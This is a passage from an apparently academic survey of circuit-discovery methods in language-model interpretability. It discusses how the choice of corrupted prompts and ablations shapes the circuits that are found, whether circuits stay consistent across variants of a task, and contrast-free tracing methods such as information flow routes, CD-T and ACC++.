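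Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile and its results "subjective". Their evidence is indirect, because they counted how often heads took part instead of patching them. A head can be equally active on two prompts and still pass on different information, such as "17" on one and "01" on the other. Patching swaps one for the other and so detects the head. This is how the original study could find the greater-than heads with a contrast that doesn't switch them off. Similarly, on IOI, heads that attend to the previous token take part about equally on the ordinary prompts and on those with three unrelated names, yet Wang and colleagues' patching put such heads in the circuit.

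Comparing the two contrasts shows that they remove different things. Ending the start year in 01 changes the number that the model compares against, while ending it in 00 comes closer to removing the comparison. Patching with 01 would miss a component that does the same thing for every start year from 01 upwards, even though that component would be essential to the comparison. Calling a circuit found with 01 the complete mechanism for comparing years is therefore an overstatement.

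### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice prompt has a question, several options and a label for each option, and a researcher can corrupt any of them. One item in ARC, a collection of school science questions, is "How does a tiger get stripes?" The options are its environment, its food, its offspring and its parents, and the answer is D. In their corrupted versions, Mueller and colleagues keep the question and the options but change the labels to the numbers 1 to 4 or to random letters, or move the right answer to another place in the list. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) corrupt questions of this type by keeping the options and their labels and replacing the question with "Which is the most possible answer?"

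Suppose some component identifies the tiger's parents as the source of its stripes. If only the labels change, this component has the same output on both prompts, so patching it has no effect. The search returns the components that turn the chosen option into "D" on one prompt and "4" on the other, because their outputs differ. If the question is replaced instead, the model can no longer connect stripes with parents, so the circuit now includes the components that make this connection and those that carry the result to the output. Components that only recognise a list of labelled options drop out of the circuit.

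Wu and Barez similarly write that their contrast captures the interaction between the question and the options, while the benchmark's circuits contain mainly connections for matching labels. They infer this from how the prompts differ, without comparing the two circuits on the same questions. The inference is plausible, and it matters because what a method reports as "the circuit" for science questions might only match labels and contain nothing specific to science.

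Mueller and colleagues changed only the format of the ARC questions, because these don't follow a template and it is hard to change their content while keeping the tokens lined up. They could change the content of their simpler questions about the colours of objects. For example, they could turn "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?" into the same question about a banana, although this leaves the right answer at D.

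Removing the question causes a problem of its own, because a model may still favour the right option, for instance due to its place in the list. Wu and Barez tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a set of marketing questions, measuring the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. In one example, this difference rose from 0.17 to 0.39 when they removed the question. As a result, a circuit with a difference of 0.09, about half the full model's 0.17, received a faithfulness of 1.32.

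They replaced the usual score with one that stays between 0 and 1 and penalises a circuit for departing from the full model in either direction:

1 − min( |m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|, 1 ).

As before, m(G), m(C) and m(∅) are the metric's values for the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model. The marketing circuit scores 0.68 on this measure. The corrupted prompt still determines m(∅), which sets the scale, so the new score depends on the contrast as the old one did. In the three-component example, it gives the same two results, 1 and 0.5.

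### Changing only the contrast

The best way to see what a contrast does is to hold everything else fixed. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, did this with Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They wanted to steer the model, which means adding something to its residual stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. Their circuits consist of features, which they obtained with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's values as a long list of features with only a few active at once. A connection joins two features in neighbouring layers of the set they examined if both are active on the same prompt and point in similar directions. Its score is

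share of target prompts with the connection − share of contrast prompts with the connection.

The 30 connections, or edges, with the highest scores form the circuit. One set of target prompts tends to lead to toxic text. Another tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, through multiple-choice questions in which a user states an opinion. In the table, overlap is the edge overlap with the original circuit, and reduction is how far steering lowered the toxicity or sycophancy score. The last row is a check on sampling noise, in which both the target prompts and the contrast prompts were redrawn at random.

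| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.070 |
| New sample from the same source | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0 | 0 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0 | 0 |
| Original source, all prompts redrawn | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.073 |

For toxicity, the circuit found with general web text had an overlap of only 0.07 with the original. At that overlap, two circuits of 30 connections share just 4. Redrawing the prompts at random lowered the overlap to 0.43, so the 0.36 with Wikipedia text could be mostly noise, but 0.07 is well below 0.43. Steering still worked. Saadatinia and colleagues steer by averaging the directions of all the features in a layer's part of the circuit, and these averages stayed fairly similar even though the individual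 connections changed.

For sycophancy, however, using Wikipedia or general web text as the contrast produced a circuit that shared no connections with the original, and steering had no effect. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to the contrast text lacking the multiple-choice format, and their formula shows why that would matter. Suppose a connection that responds to the format is present on every target prompt, and one that responds to the user's opinion is present on 60% of them. If neither is present on Wikipedia text, they score 1 and 0.6, so format connections fill the circuit first. If the contrast prompts are also multiple-choice questions, the format connection scores 0 and is left out. In the three-component example, the format component was included for the same reason when the contrast was an unrelated recipe.

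Even a new sample of multiple-choice contrasts reduced sycophancy by only 0.014, and Saadatinia and colleagues elsewhere treat anything below 0.02 as noise. A matching format therefore did not guarantee a useful circuit. To choose the contrast, somebody had to recognise that the format was incidental and that agreeing with the user was the behaviour of interest, because the model's activations alone would not have been enough to determine this.

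The test is limited as evidence about circuit discovery in general for two reasons. First, its connections show which features are active together, whereas patching measures what happens when an experimenter changes a value. Second, low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) varied how common the tokens in a copying task were and found circuits with different connections that performed the same computation. The study changed the prompts and not the contrast, but the same caution applies here, so a researcher should test each circuit under the other's contrast before concluding that two contrasts reveal two mechanisms.

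*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports such a test on ESM-3, a protein language model that predicts amino acids instead of words. The task was to detect repeated stretches in a protein, and the corrupted sequences were made by replacing or rearranging amino acids in several ways. The resulting circuits shared a core of components, and the choice of method affected their size more than their mechanism. This is reassuring, but all the methods were meant to isolate repeat detection, so they resemble different ways of replacing the second "John" with another name. Moving from matched questions to Wikipedia text, by contrast, changes what differs between the two sets of prompts.

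### Zeros, averages and corrupted values

Researchers can also change the contrast without touching the prompts, by changing what they put in place of a component's output. Miller and colleagues took the published IOI circuit, which preserved 87% of the full model's logit difference, and measured it again under other conditions:

- Using values from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered the score, although the drop was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.
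- Ablating at every token position, instead of respecting the positions named in the circuit, also lowered it.
- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it. The median went well above 100% in the version that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.
- Averaging over a larger set of corrupted prompts raised it as well.

The score also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. So although the average was 87%, the circuit does much better or much worse than the model on many prompts.

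These measurements keep the circuit fixed, so they show that the score depends on the ablation, but not that a search would find a different circuit. To examine that, Miller and colleagues used the compiled transformers on which ACDC had done badly, where the true algorithm is known. One of these models computes the share of tokens that are the letter x. In this model, one connection carries position numbers to an attention head, and the model uses nothing else from that connection. Replacing the connection's values with zeros erases the position numbers, so the circuit has to include the connection. If the replacement values come from another input of the same length, the position numbers stay the same and the connection can be left out.

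Conmy and colleagues had listed the correct connections based on replacing values with zeros, but in the runs that scored badly, they searched using values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues revised the list to match the search, ACDC and two other methods, which they adapted to work on connections, recovered the circuits perfectly. The earlier low scores were largely due to the mismatch between the list and the search.

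Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out a token's position is part of the task, so neither list is the true circuit in its own right. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until somebody specifies the ablation and the metric. On IOI, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to those who take that behavior as given. Zero ablation reveals this mechanism only if the metric is something other than the logit difference, which largely leaves it out.

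### Subjective results or different questions

Two competent researchers can start from the same model and the same clean prompts and publish different circuits because they chose different corrupted prompts. Ferrando and Voita call such results subjective because they depend on the template a person prefers. This criticism has some merit, since the model does not determine which corrupted prompt a researcher should use.

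In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen describes this kind of dependence in why-questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why Adam ate it rather than somebody else, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than leaving it alone. Each version has its own answer, and all of the answers can be correct. Van Fraassen therefore defines a why-question by the fact to be explained, a set of alternatives called the contrast class, and a relation that determines what kind of reason counts as relevant. In circuit discovery, the behaviour on the clean prompt corresponds to the fact, the corrupted prompt supplies the alternative, and the choice of graph and ablation corresponds roughly to the relevance relation.

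Peter Lipton's "Contrastive Explanation" (1990) is even closer to activation patching. Lipton argues that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. A standard example is paresis, a late complication that only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop. Syphilis explains why Jones developed paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, did not. Although syphilis caused Jones's paresis, it can't explain why he developed it and Doe did not, because Doe had syphilis too. Similarly, the format component always adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", but patching detects it only if the corrupted prompt has a different format.

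On this view, a person chooses the question and the model determines the answer. Anyone who patches the three-component model with the "Sally" prompt will measure 0, 3 and 0, whatever they hoped to find. The compiled transformers support this view, since both ways of replacing values gave an exact answer once the list of correct connections matched the search. Lipton also holds that a sensible contrastive question needs two cases with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. A sycophantic answer and a Wikipedia article have little in common, which fits the failure that Saadatinia and colleagues observed.

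Not every philosopher accepts that all explanation is contrastive. David Lewis argues in "Causal Explanation" (1986) that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and that a contrast only indicates which part of that history the questioner wants. If Lewis is right, the complete causal history of the three-component model's output includes all three components, whatever question is asked. But patching with a corrupted prompt can't recover all of that history, because it can't detect a component whose output is the same on both prompts. So on either view of explanation, a circuit found by patching explains only the difference between the model's behavior on the two prompts.

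The contrastive reading fits most of the evidence better than the charge of subjectivity does, but it only accounts for changes that come from a changed question. When Saadatinia and colleagues redrew their prompts from the same sources, the question stayed the same, but the overlap between circuits still fell to 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy. This drop reflects instability in the method, which no theory of explanation can justify.

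On this reading, researchers still need to state the contrast. "Syphilis explains why Jones became ill" is a good answer or a bad one depending on whether Jones is being compared with Smith or with Doe, and a reader who doesn't know which can't assess it. Phrases such as "the IOI circuit" can cause the same confusion. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their experimental procedure precisely. That description has to include the corrupted prompts, what replaced each ablated value, and the metric. Without these details, readers can't check a claim that the one-component circuit is fully faithful, since it is true for the "Sally" prompt and false for the recipe.

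## Do different examples of one task use the same circuit?

Experiments published in 2026 show that a model often handles prompts from the same task differently, although some of the apparent differences come from the search methods themselves. This is a problem for most circuit-finding methods, because they average scores over a dataset, which makes sense only if the model handles all the prompts alike. These methods therefore depend on human judgement about which prompts belong to the same task. For example, a human reader would say that an IOI prompt is the same task whether it uses "Mary and John" or "Person X and Person Y", and would solve both versions in the same way.

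### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues began with a case in which the assumption of a shared circuit is plainly false, a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from two different tasks. In one task, entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and then has to name the object in one of them. The other task is addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". They first used EAP-IG to search for a circuit for each task in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping 5% of the connections. Then they repeated the search on the mixed dataset.

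| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit is useless for entity binding and the entity-binding circuit is nearly useless for addition, so the model appears to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. But the circuit found on the mixed dataset works on both, and a researcher could not tell from its faithfulness scores alone that it combines two mechanisms.

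Averaging scores across prompts can combine connections from two tasks into one circuit. For example, a connection that scores 10 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt averages 5. It stays in the top 5% because the great majority of connections score close to 0 on both tasks. The make-up of the mixed circuit is consistent with this explanation, as 28% of its connections belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither.

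Using EAP-IG, Rai and colleagues saw the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tested, and every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. The two tasks also don't need to be equally common in the dataset. When they mixed IOI with sequence completion in GPT-2 small, 30% IOI prompts were enough for the circuit to reach 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated IOI circuit.

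The older method, EAP, reproduced the pattern in seven of nine combinations. One of the two exceptions was addition with entity binding, where scores of 0.71 and 0.08 meant that the circuit largely worked on only one of the tasks. A mixed dataset often, but not always, produces a circuit that works on everything in it, so high faithfulness can't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

### 136 pairs of variants

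Nobody would mix addition with entity binding by accident. The practical worry is that prompts for a single task might be mixed in the same way. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants add people or boxes, some change the word order or grammar, and some replace names with letters. They compared variants that differ in only one of these respects. For variants i and j, they took the circuit found with i, tested it on prompts from j, and computed

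shortfall = (faithfulness of j's own circuit on j) − (faithfulness of i's circuit on j).

They counted the transfer as a failure if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor, roughly the largest difference that redrawing the test prompts would produce by itself. They ran the comparison in both directions, on up to three models per task.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
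|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for three-quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Three of them come from replacing the names in IOI with letters, which caused failures in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found with names reached a faithfulness of 0.56 on the letter prompts, where the letter circuit reached 0.83. On the name prompts, the letter circuit reached 0.60 and the name circuit 0.73. Another three pairs compare questions about the last box in a list of eight with questions about an earlier one. A few of these failures are narrow, though. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,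 an Alibaba model, the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, against 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit. That gap of 5.9 percentage points barely exceeds the noise floor of 5.3.

One-way transfer is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or that the two may partly overlap. Their detailed results are also compatible with one of the two circuits being poor. In GPT-2 small, the circuit they found with passive IOI prompts ("John was given a drink by") has a faithfulness of only 0.52 on those same prompts. A circuit found with active prompts that mention John first reaches 0.85 on both the passive prompts and its own. The passive circuit reaches 0.72 on the active prompts, so the pair counts as a one-way transfer. But the active circuit is better on both kinds of prompt, as one would expect if both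 variants used the same mechanism and the passive search had missed part of it. The noise floor can't rule this out, because Rai and colleagues redrew only the test prompts and kept the circuits fixed.

The count also weights small and large failures equally. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first of eight boxes scores 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit. No addition circuit falls short by more than about 0.03, yet two of the five addition pairs count as one-way transfers because the noise floor for addition is so low.

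All nine sequence-completion pairs transferred in both directions, even though the edge overlap between some of the circuits was only 0.40. Sequence completion can be described without any human concepts, but this result is not enough to conclude that such tasks have a single mechanism, because Rai and colleagues varied only the length of the repeated pattern. They did not try anything like the change from names to letters, which broke the IOI circuits in every model.

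### Sentence templates and name order

Wu and colleagues used their method, CEAP, to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, rather than one per variant, and measured the overlap between every pair. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Noise in the method would lower the overlap everywhere, so it can't easily explain why the overlap depends on the template.

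The templates do require the model to do different things, however, even though a linguist would call both cases agreement. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb has to agree with a noun near the beginning, so attention heads must carry the information that the noun is plural to the end of the prompt. In "The teachers the parents", the verb has to agree with the last word, so the information is already at the end. The corrupted prompts also change early words in one template and the last word in the other, so some of the variation between templates may come from the contrast.

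Wu and colleagues tested two such prompts, whose circuits had an edge overlap of 0.13, by running each prompt with the other's circuit. On the prompt about teachers and parents, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones, while the circuit from the senators prompt gave them 0.22 less. The reverse swap had a much smaller effect. On the senators prompt, the full model favoured the right forms by 0.35, and the circuit from the other prompt still favoured them by 0.26.

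Wu and colleagues tested whether having fewer weights forces a model to handle all templates in the same way, since it might have no room for separate circuits. They used Python-writing models that other researchers had trained with most weights set to zero. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The average overlap between templates was 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in the sparse model closest to it in performance. On a second task, involving "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both. Among the sparse models, those with fewer non-zero weights had more overlap between templates, but they also had more overlap between the two tasks. The extra sharing could therefore come from each component doing more jobs rather than from the templates sharing an algorithm.

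In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. Their method, ACC++, uses no corrupted prompt, so the choice of contrast can't explain differences between circuits. They applied it to IOI prompts with two orders of names and 15 wordings, and grouped the resulting circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, depending on whether the prompt mentions the right answer first ("Mary and John ... John") or second ("John and Mary ... John"). The wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. Which IOI prompts belong together therefore depends on the model, and a researcher couldn't group them from the sentences alone.

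Franco and colleagues also examined how the two clusters in GPT-2 small differ. In both, an attention head in layer 9 copies the right name, but it uses different information to find it. If the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the copying head uses that mark. A name that comes first can't have this mark, so the head uses more general cues about the sentence's parallel structure. These descriptions are only suggestive, since a language model wrote and graded them.

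Rai and colleagues classed transfer between the two name orders in GPT-2 small as one-way. The circuit from prompts with the correct name second scored 0.55 on prompts with the correct name first, where the dedicated circuit scored only 0.59. Franco and colleagues found a sharper division partly because they distinguish between circuits that use the same connection to carry different information, whereas Rai and colleagues record only which connections are present. Similarly, in mGPT, a model trained on many languages, the components largely recurred across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of IOI, but part of the information passing between them was specific to each language.

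### Whole components and single neurons

Whether two examples appear to use the same circuit also depends on the size of the parts a researcher counts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this on six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They counted whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) in one analysis and individual neurons within the MLP blocks in another. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit, Cᵢ. The task circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of these. Their measure of consistency is

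reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|, over all examples i.

A reuse of 100% would mean that every unit in every example's circuit also belongs to the task circuit.

They then tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. They set the units in a task's circuit to zero, measured how much the model's accuracy on that task fell, and subtracted the average fall caused by removing the circuits of the other five tasks. The table gives their results with EAP-IG.

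| Unit | Median reuse across examples | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole components | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Different examples of a task seem to use the same circuit when circuits are compared by whole components. But removing another task's circuit hurts performance almost as much as removing the task's own, so we learn little from the shared components about how the model performs that particular task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads, one of which attends mostly to the start-of-text marker regardless of the task. Components like these probably do general work that the model needs for almost everything.

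Neurons give the opposite result. They are specific to a task, but any two examples of that task share few of them. This doesn't prove that each example has its own mechanism. Two addition problems might go through the same steps while different neurons respond to the particular numbers. IOI is an exception to the specificity result, since removing the IOI neurons left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

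In the one model Li and Subramani tested, features from sparse autoencoders, which many researchers hoped would be a better unit, were about as specific to a task as neurons and only slightly more consistent across its examples. Whether different examples use the same circuit therefore depends on the unit researchers choose, and none of these three units gave circuits that were both consistent and specific.

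### How much of the variation comes from the method?

If a method gave a different circuit every time, any two variants would appear to use different circuits. Rai and colleagues split the prompts for a single variant into two halves and found a circuit with each. The edge overlap between these two circuits was 0.58, compared with 0.30 to 0.48 for the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction. Two random sets of edges of the same size would overlap by about 0.03. The seven pairs were therefore 0.52 to 0.70 short of complete overlap, while the two halves of a single variant were 0.42 short. On this rough estimate, sampling accounts for 60% to 80% of the difference in edges. The true share is probably lower, because half a dataset gives a noisier circuit than the whole.

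In some cases, sampling may account for all of the difference between circuits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that grade text. On one task, circuits found before and after rewording the instructions had an edge overlap of 0.75, no lower than the 0.65 to 0.70 between circuits found on two halves of the same data. Renaming the prompt's field labels as well lowered the overlap by a further 0.10 to 0.25, so the effect of rewording can depend on which words change.

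Switching to another attribution method can change the circuit more than switching to another task. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in EAP-IG with a different estimate of how much each unit contributes. For the same task, the component circuits from the two methods had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

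Low overlap is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms because a search can find nearly separate circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for IOI circuits and penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. Their edge overlap was 4.1%, close to chance. The task was the same for both, so different prompts can't explain the difference. However, the search was designed to avoid overlap, and the test required only that a circuit rank the two names correctly. Even so, the result is a further reason to test transfer, as Rai and colleagues did, instead of relying on overlap.

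Better estimates would remove only some of the variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of patching every connection in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts. The effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, and fast methods such as EAP added further errors. They treat this variation as a statistical problem and recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how stable the circuit is. This is sound advice, but some of the variation may arise because different prompts use different circuits. If a connection matters only when the correct name comes second, its exact effect will differ between prompts, and a larger sample will only give a more precise average of two different mechanisms.

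The method can therefore explain much of the low overlap in general. It explains less convincingly why circuits fall into groups by template or name order, especially since CEAP and ACC++ both find such groups and work in quite different ways. Random error should not depend on the order of the names. One template could cause a systematic error, for instance by making the model so confident that the gradients almost vanish, but ACC++ doesn't start from the same gradients.

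### Should a circuit describe a prompt, a mechanism or a task?

One response to these results is to study circuits for individual prompts. Franco and colleagues find a circuit for each prompt, then group similar circuits and pick a typical one from each group. Wu and Barez also look for circuits for single queries. This approach doesn't assume that a task has one mechanism, but a circuit for one prompt is of little use unless it applies to others. Wu and Barez also use nine paraphrases of each query to find its circuit. For IOI, these "paraphrases" are nine other prompts from the same dataset, and for science questions, GPT-4o rewords the original. A person or a model trained on human text still decides which prompts belong together, so the method still depends on a human notion of the task, but at a different step.

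It is also difficult to test a circuit on a single prompt. Wu and colleagues describe a prompt on which a circuit of 31 connections had a faithfulness within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1. When they allowed more connections, the gap grew to about 80. The model barely showed the behaviour on such prompts, so the faithfulness formula divided by a number close to zero. A small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence, and it takes many prompts to tell whether it has.

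Rai and colleagues argue that a circuit should describe a mechanism and cover the examples that rely on the same computation. This would suit GPT-2 small on IOI, where two groups cover all 15 wordings. To identify examples that share a computation without relying on the task's name, they propose clustering examples by their attribution scores. Someone must still work out what the examples in each cluster have in common, and there may be no short description of it.

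Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because different templates activate different circuits and the number of possible templates is unlimited. They warn that an engineer who adjusted a known circuit to change the model's behaviour could not be sure of the effect on an unfamiliar template. That warning is fair, given the failed swap between the two agreement prompts. But an unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits. Their 15 sentence patterns for subject–verb agreement fell into only two groups in GPT-2 small, and a complete account of the task might need only a few circuits.

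One way to decide between these views is to keep adding templates and count the groups. If the number soon levels off, and circuits from the existing groups remain faithful on templates not used in the search, then finding circuits for mechanisms is a realistic goal. If almost every new template needs a new circuit, Wu and colleagues are right about the task, and researchers may have to settle for explaining prompts one at a time. For the count to be meaningful, researchers would need to repeat the search on fresh samples of each template, using at least two attribution methods and the same kind of contrast throughout. Two templates should count as different only if their circuits transfer to each other less well than circuits from repeated searches on one template do.

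An experimenter would also have to intervene on the model to find out whether different connections perform different computations. For the copying head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, they could replace the information it uses to find a name with what it receives under the other name order, then check whether it still attends to the right name. If it does, the two clusters are variations on one algorithm. If it fails in both directions, while swaps between prompts with the same name order succeed, the model uses at least two mechanisms for IOI.

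## Can a circuit be traced without a contrast?

Several methods trace a circuit from a single prompt, with no corrupted prompt to compare it with. They start at the model's output and work backwards through the values computed on that prompt, keeping the components that contributed most at each step. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which aspects of the prompt matter, so they can apply these methods to almost any text. But the result includes components that do general work, such as handling grammar, and researchers need another way to pick out those specific to the behaviour.

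In the three-component model from earlier, a trace without a contrast would return the format, repetition and copying components, which supply a third, a half and a sixth of the logit of "Mary". This correctly accounts for the logit but, unlike the comparison with the "Sally" prompt, doesn't single out the repetition component.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita treat each state of the residual stream, at one token position and one depth, as a node in a graph. A state is a sum of vectors: the previous state at that position, plus the output of an MLP block or whatever the attention heads bring from other positions. Their algorithm finds the "information flow routes" to a prediction:

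1. Start at the final state at the position where the model makes its prediction.
2. Score every vector in the sum that produced this state.
3. Keep the connections that score above a threshold τ.
4. Move to the states at the other end of those connections and repeat, down to the input tokens.

The score depends on how near a vector lies to the sum. If y = z₁ + … + z_m, then

proximity(z_j, y) = max( ‖y‖₁ − ‖z_j − y‖₁, 0 )

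importance(z_j, y) = proximity(z_j, y) / Σ proximity(z_k, y), summed over all k,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the vectors (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) add up to y = (4, 2), which has a length of 6. Their distances from y are 1, 4 and 7, so their proximities are 5, 2 and 0, and their importances are 5/7, 2/7 and 0. With τ at 0.03, the value used for IOI, the first two connections stay. The third vector scores 0 because it is farther from y than a vector of zeros would be, even though it did change the sum.

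The formula doesn't include "Mary" or any other answer, so a researcher needs no metric, but a high score also doesn't show that a connection made "Mary" more likely. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues call the method "non-causal". The method also takes each head's attention as given, so a route can show that a head carried information from "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why it attended to "Mary".

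The method is fast because it needs only one forward pass per prompt. Ferrando and Voita traced 50 IOI prompts in 5 seconds, compared with a published figure of 8 minutes for ACDC. EAP is also fast even though it uses corrupted prompts, so a method can save time without dropping the contrast.

On IOI, the routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. Several other heads appeared in nearly every route but were not in the circuit found by hand. These generic heads dropped out only when Ferrando and Voita also traced the prompts with three unrelated names and subtracted how often each head appeared in those routes.

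Ferrando and Voita used comparisons in the same way on Llama 2-7B, a larger model from Meta, to find heads that specialise in one kind of text. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on general web text, and several heads were active for addition but not subtraction, or the reverse. In each case, they made the comparison after the search. This order lets researchers trace each set of prompts once and then try many comparisons, as Ferrando and Voita did with start years ending in "01" and "00".

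The routes do less well in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, which measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged across circuit sizes. For Llama 3.1, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports an average distance of 0.59 across tasks, where 0 is perfect. But the benchmark favours methods that use a contrast, because it replaces ablated values with values from corrupted prompts. A generic component with the same output on the original and corrupted prompts therefore takes up room in the circuit without improving its score.

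### Contextual decomposition

A contrast can also enter a method as an average. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents CD-T, a method that splits a component's output into a relevant part β and an irrelevant part γ, then follows both through the network. CD-T adapts a 2018 technique for an older type of network. In that technique, the relevant part was whatever came from words the researcher had chosen.

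For each operation in a transformer, CD-T has a rule that splits the result into a relevant and an irrelevant part. Attention, for example, multiplies a query from one token by a key from another. If the query is 2 + 1 and the key is 3 + 1, with the relevant part first in each sum, the product is 12. CD-T counts 2 × 3 = 6 as relevant and the remaining 6 as irrelevant. The two parts always add up to the value the model computed, so CD-T needs no gradients.

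To find a circuit, Hsu and colleagues split the output a(s) of each attention head s as follows:

β = a(s) − μ(s) and γ = μ(s),

where μ(s) is the head's average output over some set of prompts. They first measure how much the relevant part contributes to the task's metric, such as the logit difference. The heads that contribute most become the targets for the next round, in which an earlier head's score is

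R(s, T) = Σ ‖β_t‖₁ / ‖γ_t‖₁, summed over all heads t in the target set T.

Here β_t and γ_t are the two parts of the target head's output after the split has travelled from s to t. The search stops when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or no longer improves.

In the CD-T experiments, μ(s) is an average over corrupted prompts, although Hsu and colleagues write that the method requires no "manually-crafted examples". For IOI, these are the usual prompts with three unrelated names. The prompts for the year-span task have impossible end years, and those for the Python task have random variable names. If a head's output on an IOI prompt equals its average on the three-name prompts, β is 0 and the head scores 0. CD-T therefore leaves out the same generic heads that patching does.

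CD-T separated the heads in circuits found by hand from other heads almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.97 out of 1. But those circuits came from much the same contrasts, which affects how to read the score. Hsu and colleagues also tried replacing the averages with zeros, which removes the need for corrupted prompts. The resulting circuits were about as faithful on IOI but tended to be less faithful on the other two tasks.

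### ACC++

Information flow routes do not show why a head attended to one token and not another. ACC++, the method Franco and colleagues used to trace a circuit for each prompt, looks for the earlier components that caused the head to attend where it did.

When an attention head processes token d, it gives a score to every token s up to that point, then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The score depends on the residual-stream vectors of the two tokens, x_d and x_s, and on a matrix Ω that combines the head's query and key weights. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, rewrites Ω as a sum of separate channels:

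score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σ σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s), summed over all k.

Each channel k has a strength σ_k and two directions, u_k and v_k. It contributes most when x_d points along u_k and x_s points along v_k. These directions come from the model's weights, so they don't depend on anyone's choice of prompts.

Since x_d is itself a sum of earlier components' outputs, Franco and colleagues can pair every earlier component with every channel. Each pair is a candidate signal, and they do the same for the vectors of the tokens receiving attention. ACC++ then works as follows:

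1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends strongly.
2. Rank the candidate signals by their contribution to the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
3. Remove the signals in that order, recalculating the attention weight each time, until it falls below a threshold τ.
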